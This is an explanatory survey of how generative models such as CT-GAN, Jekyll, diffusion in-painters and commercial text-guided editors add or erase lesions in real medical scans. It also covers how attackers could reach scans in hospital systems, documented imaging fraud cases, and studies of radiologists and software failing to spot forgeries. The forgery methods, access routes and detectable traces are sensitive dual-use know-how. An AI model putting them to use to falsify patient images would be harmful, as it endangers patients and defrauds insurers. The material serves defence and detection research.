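# Generative Tampering with Medical Scans and Training Defences Against It

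## What is an altered medical scan, and who would make one?

An altered medical scan is an image of a real patient whose content someone has changed after the scanner made it. The changes discussed here are lesion injection, which adds a tumour, a bleed or other abnormal tissue (a lesion) that the patient does not have, and lesion removal, which erases a real one. Forgers once had to do this by hand in photo-editing software, but generative models, which learn from example images to produce new ones, can now do it automatically. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) added lung cancer to real scans and removed it from others, and the radiologists hired for the study accepted most of the altered scans as real.

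Researchers have since proposed several defences. In one, a defender trains a network against a copy of the attacker's model to make small changes to each scan, so that any later edit will look wrong. Whether this defence is worthwhile for a hospital depends on what a scan consists of, who handles it before it reaches a doctor, and who would want to forge one.

### What a scan records

In an ordinary X-ray, rays pass through the body to a detector. Bone stops more of them than soft tissue does, and everything along the beam's path overlaps in one flat image. Computed tomography (CT) also uses X-rays, but the source turns around the patient and a computer calculates how strongly each point inside the body absorbs them, producing a stack of cross-sections, or slices. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a similar stack using strong magnets and radio waves. Mirsky and colleagues report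 that American hospitals and clinics performed about 79 million CT scans and 38 million MRI scans in 2016.

Each slice is a grid of pixels, and because a slice has thickness, each pixel stands for a small block of tissue called a voxel. A CT slice measures at least 512 by 512 pixels, so a lung scan of 600 slices holds over 157 million voxels.

In CT the number stored for a voxel has a physical meaning. The Hounsfield scale compares the tissue's absorption of X-rays, written $\mu$, with that of water and air:

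$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

On a CT scan, water measures 0 Hounsfield units and air −1000, while dense bone can exceed +1000. A screen cannot usefully show that whole range in shades of grey, so the radiologist picks a narrower band, such as one for lung or another for bone. MRI has no equivalent fixed scale, and the same tissue can have different values on different machines.

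All this makes a CT scan harder to forge than a photograph. A lung nodule, for example, is a roughly round lump of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm are harmless, and larger ones may be cancer. Healthy lung is mostly air and lies far below zero on the Hounsfield scale, so a solid nodule looks pale against a dark background. A forger has to get the nodule's Hounsfield values right, keep its shape consistent from one slice to the next, and attach it believably to the nearby airway or lung wall. Copying a tumour from another patient's scan is also risky, because CT scanners leave local noise patterns, and the noise in the pasted patch may not match its surroundings.

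### From the scanner to the reader

A technician runs the scanner from a nearby workstation, which sends the images to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The central PACS server stores the images and sends them to authorized users. The files follow DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, which stores patient details and scanner settings with the pixels. A radiologist opens the scan on another workstation and writes a report, and the treating doctor acts on that report.

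Scans also reach many other machines. Oncology and surgery departments load them from the same server. Some hospitals let radiologists read scans from home through a web page, and some patients carry their scans to the next doctor on a disc.

To change a diagnosis, an attacker must alter the scan before the radiologist reads it, either in storage or on its way across the network. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation, the PACS server or the wiring between them can reach every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only some. In a quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers reachable from the open internet. With a hospital's permission, they also intercepted scans on its internal network. The server counts date from 2019 and don't show how many of those machines an intruder could have written to.

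### Models that make images, and inputs that mislead them

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image $x$ is real. Training sets them against each other in a min-max objective, a goal in which one party minimises a quantity that the other maximises:

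$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the discriminator's weights (the internal numbers that training sets) so that it separates real images from generated ones more accurately. The second runs generated images through the discriminator, measures how readily it detects them, and works backwards to find how the generator should change. These corrections, known as gradients, pass back through the discriminator without changing its weights, so the discriminator is a frozen model during this step. A defender who trains a protective network against an attacker's generator uses the same method, with the attacker's generator frozen.

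A GAN can also do in-painting, which means filling a blanked-out region of an image from its surroundings. The generator receives the image with the region missing, and the discriminator judges the completed image in context. What the generator adds depends on its training examples. If it was trained only to complete tissue containing tumours, it will add a tumour to a new patient's scan, which is the principle behind CT-GAN.

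Diffusion models can also create and edit images, but they do so by removing noise. In training, software adds known amounts of random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To produce a new image, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate a little at a time. To edit an existing image, it can add noise to one region and then remove it while keeping the rest unchanged. A written description often guides the result.

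Networks that classify images have a weakness of their own. An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change that makes a network give the wrong answer. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and an error measure $L$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

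where $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a person notices nothing. The gradients that would normally adjust the network's weights adjust the pixels instead. Defenders can aim the same calculation at a manipulation model, the generative model that an attacker uses to edit scans. A change to the scan that makes such a model produce bad edits is a protective perturbation.

### Three things people call medical deepfakes

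The phrase "medical deepfake" is used loosely. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) includes faked doctors under the term and treats manipulated diagnostic evidence as a separate risk. Even within imaging, the term covers three different things.

A wholly synthetic scan does not show a real person. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists from six countries judged 264 X-rays, some real and some generated entirely by AI. Someone could use such an image to support a bill for an examination that never took place. It is less useful for targeting a patient who has been scanned before, because the anatomy will not match the earlier scan.

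A local edit, such as lesion injection or lesion removal, changes one region of a real scan. The rest of the anatomy is the patient's own, and so are the name and date in the file. A radiologist who compares the edited scan with an earlier one will find that they match everywhere except in the edited region, and radiologists expect to find differences such as a new tumour between two scans.

Adversarial noise changes the diagnostic software's answer without changing what the radiologist sees, so the attack is useful only where someone relies on the software. Local edits can also mislead software, as CT-GAN's did, but for a different reason. A program that reports a convincing fake tumour has correctly identified what the image shows, so making it resistant to pixel noise would not obviously help.

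### Motives, and the access each one needs

Insurance fraud takes the least effort. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a man who adds a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan after a staged car accident. He might access the scan through a small clinic, which they consider a much easier target than a hospital. A dishonest dentist or clinic owner does not need to break in, because the person who takes the image also sends it to the insurer. The insurer usually sees a copy of the image. Joerg Haist of the dental equipment maker Dentsply Sirona told Dentistry Today, a trade magazine, that his company's software keeps the original in its database whatever the user does to it, but that this protection ends once a copy leaves the network.

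Harming a patient is much harder, because the attacker must change files inside a hospital between the scan and the reading, an interval that may be short. This requires a network intrusion or an insider. One report that Mirsky and colleagues cite attributes 56% of cyber attacks on the healthcare industry to internal threats. The scenarios they describe include a political candidate who withdraws after a false cancer diagnosis and a murder committed by hiding a real cancer.

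The deception is also likely to last longer when an attacker erases a tumour from a scan than when they add one. A large new nodule usually leads to a follow-up scan, which won't show the fake tumour unless the attacker alters that scan too. A patient whose real tumour has been erased may have no reason to come back until symptoms appear.

A scientist committing research fraud already has the trial's images and could, for instance, shrink or remove tumours in the treated group. A saboteur who wants to spoil a competitor's trial has to get into the competitor's archive first. Warnings about scientists falsifying their own trials are old. *Big Data and Digitalization in Dentistry*, a review of the ethics literature, found several articles that make them, along with similar warnings about dentists and insurers.

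In the extortion scenario, an attacker alters a few scans in a hospital's archive and demands payment for a list of them. The attacker needs write access to the archive and some way to prove they have it. The forgeries need not be especially good, because the hospital would be paying to remove doubt about all its other scans.

### What has actually happened

Courts and investigators have dealt with a fair number of image frauds. Nearly all of them used genuine pictures under false labels.

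The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, in *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, describes a case that ended in a conviction. Thomas O'Lear ran a portable X-ray business for nursing homes. He billed Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, for thousands of services between 2013 and 2017 that he never provided, including about 151 for patients who had already died. When an insurer audited him, he falsified records and X-ray images. He had used the same image repeatedly, sometimes as several views of one patient and sometimes as images of different patients. A judge sentenced him in 2022.

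Chinese authorities described something similar at a private hospital in Wuxi. According to their account in *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024), doctors invented hospital stays and an ultrasound technician copied suitable images from real patients' records. Police had detained 24 suspects by October 2024. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* adds that several patients had almost identical CT images on file. Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist whom a jury convicted in 2022, used authentic X-rays of his own patients. According to Dentistry Today, he drilled into their teeth, X-rayed the damage and submitted the images as evidence of their condition before treatment.

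The closest case to an altered scan is that of William Gardner, a dentist in New Mexico. A state complaint alleged that he sent the insurer Delta Dental two X-rays of one tooth, identical in angle and outline, with advanced decay visible only in the second. The alleged method was a doctored photocopy. Dentistry Today reported that a federal ruling of January 2021, which refused to suspend the revocation of his licence, confirmed the manipulation, but the passage it quotes comes from the complaint. The manipulation remains an allegation that no criminal court settled. The Rio Rancho Observer's *Dentist back in jail for practicing without a license* reports that nine counts of false claims were dismissed when Gardner pleaded no contest to tax fraud.

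Dentistry Today describes a 1999 test in which researchers added decay, fractures and large fillings to dental X-rays. They sent the X-rays to insurers, who approved treatment in every case.

Generative AI has reached health insurance fraud, but the reported cases involve evidence other than scans. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) cites an American indictment over AI-generated recordings of patients consenting to receive products, which were used to support about $703 million in false claims. The OECD's *South Korea Launches Task Force to Combat AI-Driven Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports forged hospital documents but does not mention scans. *Forensic detection of medical image manipulation using PACS and DICOM artifacts* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) states that crime and insurance fraud through tampering have increased, but its abstract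 names no case. In June 2026 the news site TribLive reported that neither UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital and insurance group, nor the state's Medicaid agency had seen many AI-generated fraud attempts of any sort. Highmark, an insurer in the same state, was still adding software to check medical images for pixel-level anomalies.

None of these reports contains a confirmed case of someone using a generative model to alter a real patient's scan, whether for money, for a lawsuit or to do harm. Baydili and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also found very little evidence linking medical deepfakes to clinical harm.

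It is debatable how reassuring that is. O'Lear got away with crude methods for years, which suggests that most fraudsters have not needed anything better. But he was caught because he used duplicate images, as were the dentists described in Dentistry Today, one of whom used a single X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients. A generative model can produce a different image for every claim, so the forgers who have been caught are probably a poor guide to those who would use one.

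### Four kinds of defence

Defenders can protect the image by adding a perturbation before an attacker gets hold of the scan. They can harden the diagnostic model by training it on altered inputs so that such inputs mislead it less often. They can detect the edit by searching a finished scan for traces left by a generative model. They can also verify the file with a cryptographic signature, attached near the scanner, that stops matching if anyone changes the signed data.

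## How do generative models add or remove a lesion?

CT-GAN, the 2019 system that added lung cancer to real scans and removed it from others, does both by in-painting. Software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks the middle, a generator fills the gap, and the software pastes the cube back. Some later systems redraw the whole image, and others replace the GAN with a diffusion model. The newest systems take a written instruction, and the attacker needs no medical images other than the victim's scan.

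### CT-GAN fills a blank cube

Mirsky and colleagues trained two generators with the same architecture. They trained the one that adds lesions only on nodules at least 10 mm across, and the one that removes lesions only on harmless nodules under 3 mm across, so that the tissue it fills in looks healthy.

Each generator takes a cube 32 voxels on each side, with the central 16-voxel cube set to zero. The remaining seven eighths of the volume shows the surrounding lung, and the generator has to continue any airways or vessels that run into the gap.

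CT-GAN is a conditional GAN, which means that both of its networks receive an extra input to work from. Here the extra input is the blanked cube, written $x^*$. The generator takes $x^*$ instead of random numbers, and the discriminator receives $x^*$ alongside either the original cube $x$ or the completed one:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x^*, x) + \log\left(1 - D(x^*, G(x^*))\right)\right]$$

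The two networks take turns training, as in any GAN, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a cube is the original. Because the discriminator also receives the surrounding tissue, it should still give a low score to a nodule that looks fine by itself but doesn't join up with that tissue. The discriminator isn't needed after training.

CT-GAN makes the task manageable by working on a small cube of the scan. The GANs of the time could handle images of about 2 million pixels, far fewer than the number of voxels in a lung scan. The cube has 32,768 voxels, roughly 1/4,800 of such a scan, and the generator has to generate only 4,096 of them. It also has much less anatomy to learn. A network that produced whole scans would need to reproduce the patient's ribs, heart and spine accurately, whereas CT-GAN leaves them unchanged.

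The cube also helps with the shortage of training examples. Mirsky and colleagues used a free public collection of 888 CT scans, in which radiologists had marked 1,186 nodules. Only 169 of those were 10 to 16 mm across. Flipping, shifting and rotating the cubes around them produced 11,323 examples, and doing the same with 867 tiny nodules produced 58,089 examples for the removal generator. Each GAN then trained for 26 hours on one graphics card, and a finished generator makes an edit in milliseconds.

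The blank cube limits what CT-GAN can add. A solid nodule fits inside it, but a disease that spreads through an organ or changes the organ's shape does not.

### Jekyll translates the whole image

Some conditions alter a large part of an image, as an enlarged heart does in a chest X-ray. For such conditions, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Jekyll*, built a model that takes one image of a healthy patient and generates a complete new image, 256 by 256 pixels, showing the same patient with a disease. They trained versions for enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, in photographs of the back of the eye.

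The ideal training data would be pairs of images showing the same patient with and without the disease, but such pairs are rarely public. Jekyll therefore builds on CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections, here healthy images $x$ and diseased images $y$ from different people. A generator $G$ turns healthy images into diseased ones, a second generator $F$ turns diseased images into healthy ones, and each generator has its own discriminator.

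With discriminators alone, $G$ could respond to any healthy X-ray with a stranger's diseased one, since that would look perfectly real. The cycle-consistency loss rules this out by requiring that a round trip end where it began:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1\right]$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. This term preserves the patient's anatomy because $F$ receives only $G(x)$ and can restore the patient's own ribs only if $G$ kept them.

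It has an obvious loophole, though, because a generator that changes nothing passes the test perfectly. Mangaokar and colleagues found that the signs of disease are often so subtle that the GAN did more or less copy its input. They closed the loophole with a classifier $S$ that they had already trained to recognise the disease:

$$L_{\text{disease}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\left(S(G(x)),\, C_Y\right)\right]$$

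Here $C_Y$ is the disease the attacker has chosen, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is small when $S$ assigns that disease a high probability. This term preserves the intended diagnosis. Another term compares the images using a network trained to recognise individual patients, because Mangaokar and colleagues doubted that the cycle loss would always keep a patient recognisable. Otherwise, a doctor with an earlier X-ray might notice that the anatomy had changed.

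Jekyll needs far more images than CT-GAN but less detailed labels. Each version trained on roughly 34,000 to 40,000 images labelled with a diagnosis and an anonymous patient number, and nobody had to outline the diseased area. Training took about 17 hours.

Mangaokar and colleagues present Jekyll as the more practical attack because it works in a single step, while CT-GAN needs at least 14, including manual touch-ups. That comparison is not quite fair, since Mirsky and colleagues automated CT-GAN's steps. Mangaokar and colleagues also describe CT-GAN as editing one flat slice, but it edits a cube. The difference matters for the suggestion that Jekyll could handle CT by translating a scan's middle slice, because the slices on either side would still show healthy tissue.

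CycleGAN can be made to work in three dimensions. Mirsky and colleagues tried this but could not get realistic cancers. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) later used a 3D version on CT, training it to translate between blanked cubes and cubes of real tissue, so the task was again to fill a gap in the scan.

### Diffusion in-painting

GANs are awkward to train. The two networks can fail to settle, or the generator can end up producing the same few images over and over. Diffusion models avoid the contest altogether. They learn from mixtures of a real image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

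$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the mixture of image and noise. The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from close to 1 at the first step, where the image is almost clean, towards 0 at the last, where it is almost all noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the noise $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate of it.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *MSRepaint*, turned this into a lesion editor for multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves small patches of damage in the brain. Their network also receives a map of where the lesions are, so it learns what tissue looks like with and without them. To edit a scan, the software works backwards from a noisy copy. After each denoising step it keeps the network's result $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ only inside the region it is editing, and restores the patient's own scan, with a matching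 amount of noise, everywhere else:

$$\hat{x}'_{t-1} = \hat{x}_{t-1} \cdot M + x_{t-1} \cdot (1 - M)$$

The mask $M$ equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, so the network can use the real surroundings at every step, and the finished scan matches the original exactly outside the region. A separate map marks the lesions that the finished scan should contain. If that map is empty, the network fills the region with healthy tissue. If it marks the same region as $M$, the network draws a lesion there. The same model can therefore add or remove lesions, whereas CT-GAN uses a separate model for each task.

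Someone still has to outline the region. Wang and Liu (2025), in *USB*, remove brain lesions without an outline. Their software tells the network that no lesion is present and compares the network's healthy estimate $\hat{y}_0$ with the original scan $y_0$, voxel by voxel. It then pulls each voxel back towards the original with a strength of

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\alpha\, \lvert y_0 - \hat{y}_0 \rvert\right)$$

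where $\alpha$ varies from step to step. Where the two agree, $\lambda$ is near 1 and the original tissue returns. Over a lesion they disagree, so $\lambda$ is small and the healthy version remains.

Diffusion models are still hard to run in 3D, because each edit takes many passes through the model and a full-size brain volume needs a lot of memory. MSRepaint works on 2D slices, so a new lesion can jump or change shape from one slice to the next. Zhang and colleagues correct this by denoising the volume along three directions in turn and fusing the results. Other groups process less data. *LesionDiffusion* (2025) compresses each CT scan before editing it and runs the diffusion only at the site of the lesion. Zingarini and colleagues gave a 3D diffusion model the same input CT-GAN used, a small cube with a blank centre.

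### Editors that take written instructions

To put words in charge of a diffusion model, developers convert the text into numbers and feed them to the network along with the noisy image. The estimate of the noise then depends on what the text asks for. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses that dependence to find where a chest X-ray needs to change. The software adds noise to the X-ray, giving $z$, and runs the network once with the image $I$ and the instruction $T$, and once with the image alone:

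$$R = \text{normalise}\,\lvert \epsilon_{I,T}(z) - \epsilon_{I}(z) \rvert$$

$R$ is large wherever the instruction changed the estimate. Combining $R$ with stored outlines of where each finding usually appears confines the edit to one part of the chest.

That model learned from medical images, as did RadEdit, an earlier text-guided editor trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. The editors that matter most for tampering are general ones, made for ordinary pictures. A user uploads an image and types a request. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) lists more than 20 of these editors, including OpenAI's GPT-Image series, Google's Nano Banana and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. According to *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), a short instruction is enough to implant a tumour or erase a lesion. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten text-guided editors to add and remove lesions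 in chest X-rays, brain MRI slices and retinal photographs, producing a large set of forgeries for testing detectors.

This removes most of what an attacker used to need. Someone copying CT-GAN in 2019 had to find annotated scans, prepare thousands of cubes and train two networks, or at least get the published code running. An attacker using Nano Banana needs only an account and, as before, access to the victim's image, which a dishonest dentist or clinic owner already has.

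The edits vary in quality. In *Med-Banana*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave seven editors healthy images and an instruction that named a disease and little else. Two medical annotators, who did not know which editor had made which image, scored the results from 0 to 10. GPT-Image-2 averaged 6.9. Nano-Banana-2 averaged 6.7, up from 4.9 for the original Nano-Banana. Two open editors scored 5.1 and 4.5, and rose to 5.3 and 5.4 after Chen and colleagues trained them further on medical edits, still well short of the best commercial products. Averaged over the editors, chest X-rays scored highest at 6.4 and brain MRI lowest at 4.8. The scores come from only two annotators, and they measure how good the edits looked to people who knew they were judging edits, not whether a radiologist would catch one.

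These tests all use flat images, whereas CT-GAN was built for 3D scans. An editor that handles each slice of a scan separately has no way to make a tumour line up from one slice to the next. Written prompts also give little control over an abnormality's position, shape and edges in 3D CT, according to *MedSyn2* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which lets the user supply an outline as well. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025) generates whole brain volumes from text, but of invented people, so it does not alter a real patient's scan. For now, tampering has become easier mainly for X-rays, retinal photographs and single slices. An attacker who wants a convincing CT volume probably still needs a specialised model.

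Defenders can train against an open editor such as Qwen-Image-Edit by downloading its weights and passing gradients through a frozen copy. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their commercial editors private, so defenders cannot do this with a model such as GPT-Image-2.

### What the same methods are for

Hardly any of this software began as a forgery tool. Researchers were removing tumours from scans before CT-GAN appeared. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An Adversarial Learning Approach to Medical Image Synthesis for Lesion Detection*, trained a GAN to turn brain MRI and liver CT slices with tumours into healthy-looking ones. Researchers call the result a pseudo-healthy image. Subtracting it from the original makes the tumour stand out, which helps other software to find and outline it. To stop the generator from tidying up the rest of the slice, they penalised any change outside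 the lesion:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert (1 - M) \odot (G(x) - x) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M$ marks the lesion, $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, and the squared double bars sum the squared differences. Their method used cycle consistency, which also required a generator running in the opposite direction, adding tumours to healthy slices. They proposed using this generator to make extra training images.

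Researchers usually inject lesions to create such extra images, a practice known as data augmentation. Real examples are scarce because outlining lesions takes an expert's time, privacy rules restrict sharing, and some diseases are rare. *Decompose to manipulate* (2018) placed artificial nodules in lung CT scans and reports that they improved a nodule detector. *FreeTumor* (2025) does this with tumours on a much larger scale, learning from scans with and without tumour outlines. In multiple sclerosis, Zhang and colleagues found that programs trained on their synthetic lesions outlined real ones better than programs trained on a standard set of real scans.

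Lesion removal also has a practical use. Many programs that measure the brain or align one brain with another assume healthy anatomy, so tumours cause errors. Replacing the tumour in the scan with plausible tissue lets these programs run. *RARF* (2026) describes a public competition in which entrants fill in missing parts of brain MRI scans with tumour-free tissue. *Robust 3D Brain MRI Inpainting with Random Masking Augmentation* (Zhang, Weng and Chen, 2025) presents the winner of the 2025 round, a network that restores blanked regions in three dimensions and scored 0.919 on a measure of similarity where 1 means identical.

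Researchers have also used general-purpose image editors. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, trained a pneumonia classifier entirely on chest X-rays from Nano Banana. On real X-rays, the classifier ranked a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia 87.7% of the time, compared with 90.8% for one trained on the same number of real images. They also used Nano Banana to erase the labels and side markers from real X-rays, to check whether a diagnostic model had been relying on them. The model's performance barely changed, so apparently it had not been relying on them.

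It is unrealistic to keep these techniques away from forgers, because the research has obvious medical value, the code is often public, and a scan altered for a training set looks no different from one altered to deceive an insurer.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Training data needed | 2D or 3D | Region altered | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-GAN | 169 large and 867 tiny nodules, multiplied by flipping, shifting and rotating | 3D | Centre of a small cube | Blur from rescaling, artificial noise |
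| Jekyll | About 34,000 to 40,000 labelled images per version | 2D | Whole image | Low resolution, small changes everywhere |
| Diffusion in-painting | Up to thousands of scans, often with lesions outlined | Slices fused into a volume, or 3D | Masked region | Mismatched slices, a visible boundary |
| General text-guided editors | None | 2D | Potentially the whole image | Watermarks, wrong texture or contrast |

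The traces a defender can look for depend on how much of the scan is altered. In-painting leaves a boundary between real and generated tissue, and everything outside the generated region matches the original. Jekyll passes every pixel through the generator, so it leaves no such boundary, but its output is far smaller than an original chest X-ray, which can measure 2,000 by 3,000 pixels.

General-purpose editors tend to change more of the image than the lesion. In the *Med-Banana* tests, GPT-Image-2's outputs differed from their source images by an average of about 8% of the full brightness range, and Nano-Banana-2's by about 11%. Some of that difference is the added disease, which the measurements don't separate from changes elsewhere. An automated checker rejected about 2,000 edits by two open editors and cited poor imaging fidelity every time, meaning faults such as mismatched texture,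 odd contrast or artefacts at the edges. Peng and colleagues found digital watermarks and unnatural borders in Nano Banana's unprocessed images.

Some forged images contain medical errors. The doctors who advised on *MedForge* drew up guidelines for spotting forgeries, whose examples include broken blood vessels in a retinal photograph and a brain tumour without swelling around it or pressure on adjacent tissue. A generator can reproduce a tumour's texture but omit its effects on the surrounding tissue.

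Different generators may leave similar marks. Zingarini and colleagues edited CT scans with CT-GAN's network, a CycleGAN and a diffusion model, and a detector trained on edits from any one of the three recognised edits from the other two with over 91% accuracy. However, all three models worked on the same size of cube and shared the same rescaling and touch-up steps. The detector may have learned to recognise those steps, in which case it could miss edits made in a different way.

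## Can radiologists and diagnostic software tell that a scan was altered?

Radiologists who have no reason to suspect a forgery usually accept an altered scan and diagnose what it shows. When warned, they catch some forgeries but also start to doubt genuine scans. Altered scans also mislead diagnostic software. Some recent models still report a tumour after someone has erased it, but this has little to do with detecting the edit. The evidence comes from small experiments that differed in the questions radiologists had to answer.

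### The CT-GAN trial

Mirsky and colleagues tested three radiologists in two stages. In the first, the radiologists diagnosed 80 lung CT scans without knowing what the experiment was about. CT-GAN had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30, and the remaining 20 were authentic. In the second stage, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for signs of it in 20 more scans, half of them altered. Mirsky and colleagues also ran the altered scans from the first stage through a lung cancer screening model that was state of the art at the time.

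Three radiologists each read 30 scans for each type of edit, giving 90 patient readings per type. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings (99%) of injected scans, and declared the patient healthy in 81 of the 90 (90%) where CT-GAN had removed cancer. The paper's introduction instead reports 99% for injection and 94% for removal, and its results section reports 99.2% and 95.8%, perhaps because some of these figures count nodules instead of patients. The patient counts are the better measure, since someone whose scan still shows one of several tumours will still get treatment.

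The introduction also states that the screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. According to the results table, the model was wrong on all 30 scans with cancer injected but on only 26 of the 30 with cancer removed.

The 90 readings come from the same three radiologists reading the same 30 scans, so they are not independent. The radiologists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One careless reader is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but three radiologists are still a very small sample.

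After the warning, the radiologists told injected cancers from real ones with 61% accuracy, not far above guessing. They did worse on removals, at 39%. They spotted 2 of 30 removal sites and raised false alarms at 5 of 23 sites where nothing had been removed, which means they suspected untouched tissue more often than altered tissue. With so few cases, that difference could be chance. The introduction again gives different figures for this stage, with 60% of injections and 87% of removals still misdiagnosed. Mirsky and colleagues also discuss inattentional blindness, the tendency to miss something unexpected while concentrating on something else, which may help explain why the radiologists didn't catch more alterations in the first stage.

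For comparison, Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste cancers into scans without in-painting. One of the three radiologists labelled all of these scans as fake, along with three authentic ones. The pasted cancers cut through airways, had mismatched noise and didn't line up at the borders. The researchers contrast this with CT-GAN, which they say succeeds nearly every time. But CT-GAN did that well only against readers who suspected nothing, whereas the reader of the pasted scans was looking for fakes. CT-GAN still did far better than pasting when readers had been warned, which is the fairer comparison.

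### Altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues ran a larger experiment with mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and to remove it from images of patients with cancer. They then tested their own diagnostic model and five breast-imaging specialists.

The model correctly classified 44 of 74 real test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Zhou and colleagues then tested it on GAN-altered versions of those 363 images. The model classified the altered images as the attacker intended in 42 of the 44 cases where cancer was removed (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 where it was inserted (65.5%), or 69.1% overall. The overall figure mostly reflects the insertions because there were far more of them. The high success rate for removals is unsurprising, because a model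 that misses two in five real cancers already tends to classify images as cancer-free.

More worryingly, the model was apparently better at telling forged cancers from forged healthy tissue than at telling real cancers from real healthy tissue. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on altered images, which were labelled according to what the attacker wanted them to show. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues tested only this one model, which had no training against altered images.

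The specialists each labelled 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They were not asked for a diagnosis. They then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side, before labelling a new set of 440 images.

| Reader | Years in breast imaging | Altered images caught, before and after training | Real images accepted, before and after | All images correct, before and after |
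|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 61%, 58% |
| 2 | 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 58%, 57% |
| 3 | 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 67%, 75% |
| 4 | 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 82%, 82% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 53%, 46% |

Before training, the readers caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The most experienced reader caught the fewest. The best reader was the fastest, finishing the 436 images in 51 minutes, or about seven seconds each, while Reader 5 took 136 minutes and did little better than guessing. All the readers saw images reduced to roughly half their original height and width, partly because GANs become unstable at larger sizes, so they had less detail than they would in a clinic.

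### X-rays made from scratch

The most widely reported study of this kind is the experiment with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays that Tordjman et al. (2026) published in *Radiology*. All of its fakes were wholly synthetic. The radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed them, not knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated 77 of them. They then learned the purpose of the study and sorted the images into real and synthetic. Finally, they sorted 110 chest X-rays, half of which came from RoentGen, a diffusion model built for chest X-rays.

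*Des radios générées par IA bien difficiles à repérer* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2026) gives the two main results found in press reports. It says that 41% of radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted, and that after a warning the radiologists sorted 70 to 75% of images correctly. Both results match the published abstract. The 41% means that 7 of the 17 radiologists realised the set contained AI-generated images, not that they identified 41% of the fakes. With only 17 participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. Half the images in the study were synthetic, so a hospital radiologist who meets a single fake has far fewer clues.

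Radiologists averaged 75% accuracy across real and synthetic images in the GPT-4o set and 70% in the RoentGen set, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual radiologists ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o set, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The lead author told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that one in five synthetic X-rays escaped detection.

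Tordjman's team gave the same sorting task to four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage because the images came from an OpenAI generator. On the RoentGen set, the four models scored between 52% and 89%. Newer models have since replaced all four, and newer image generators have replaced GPT-4o.

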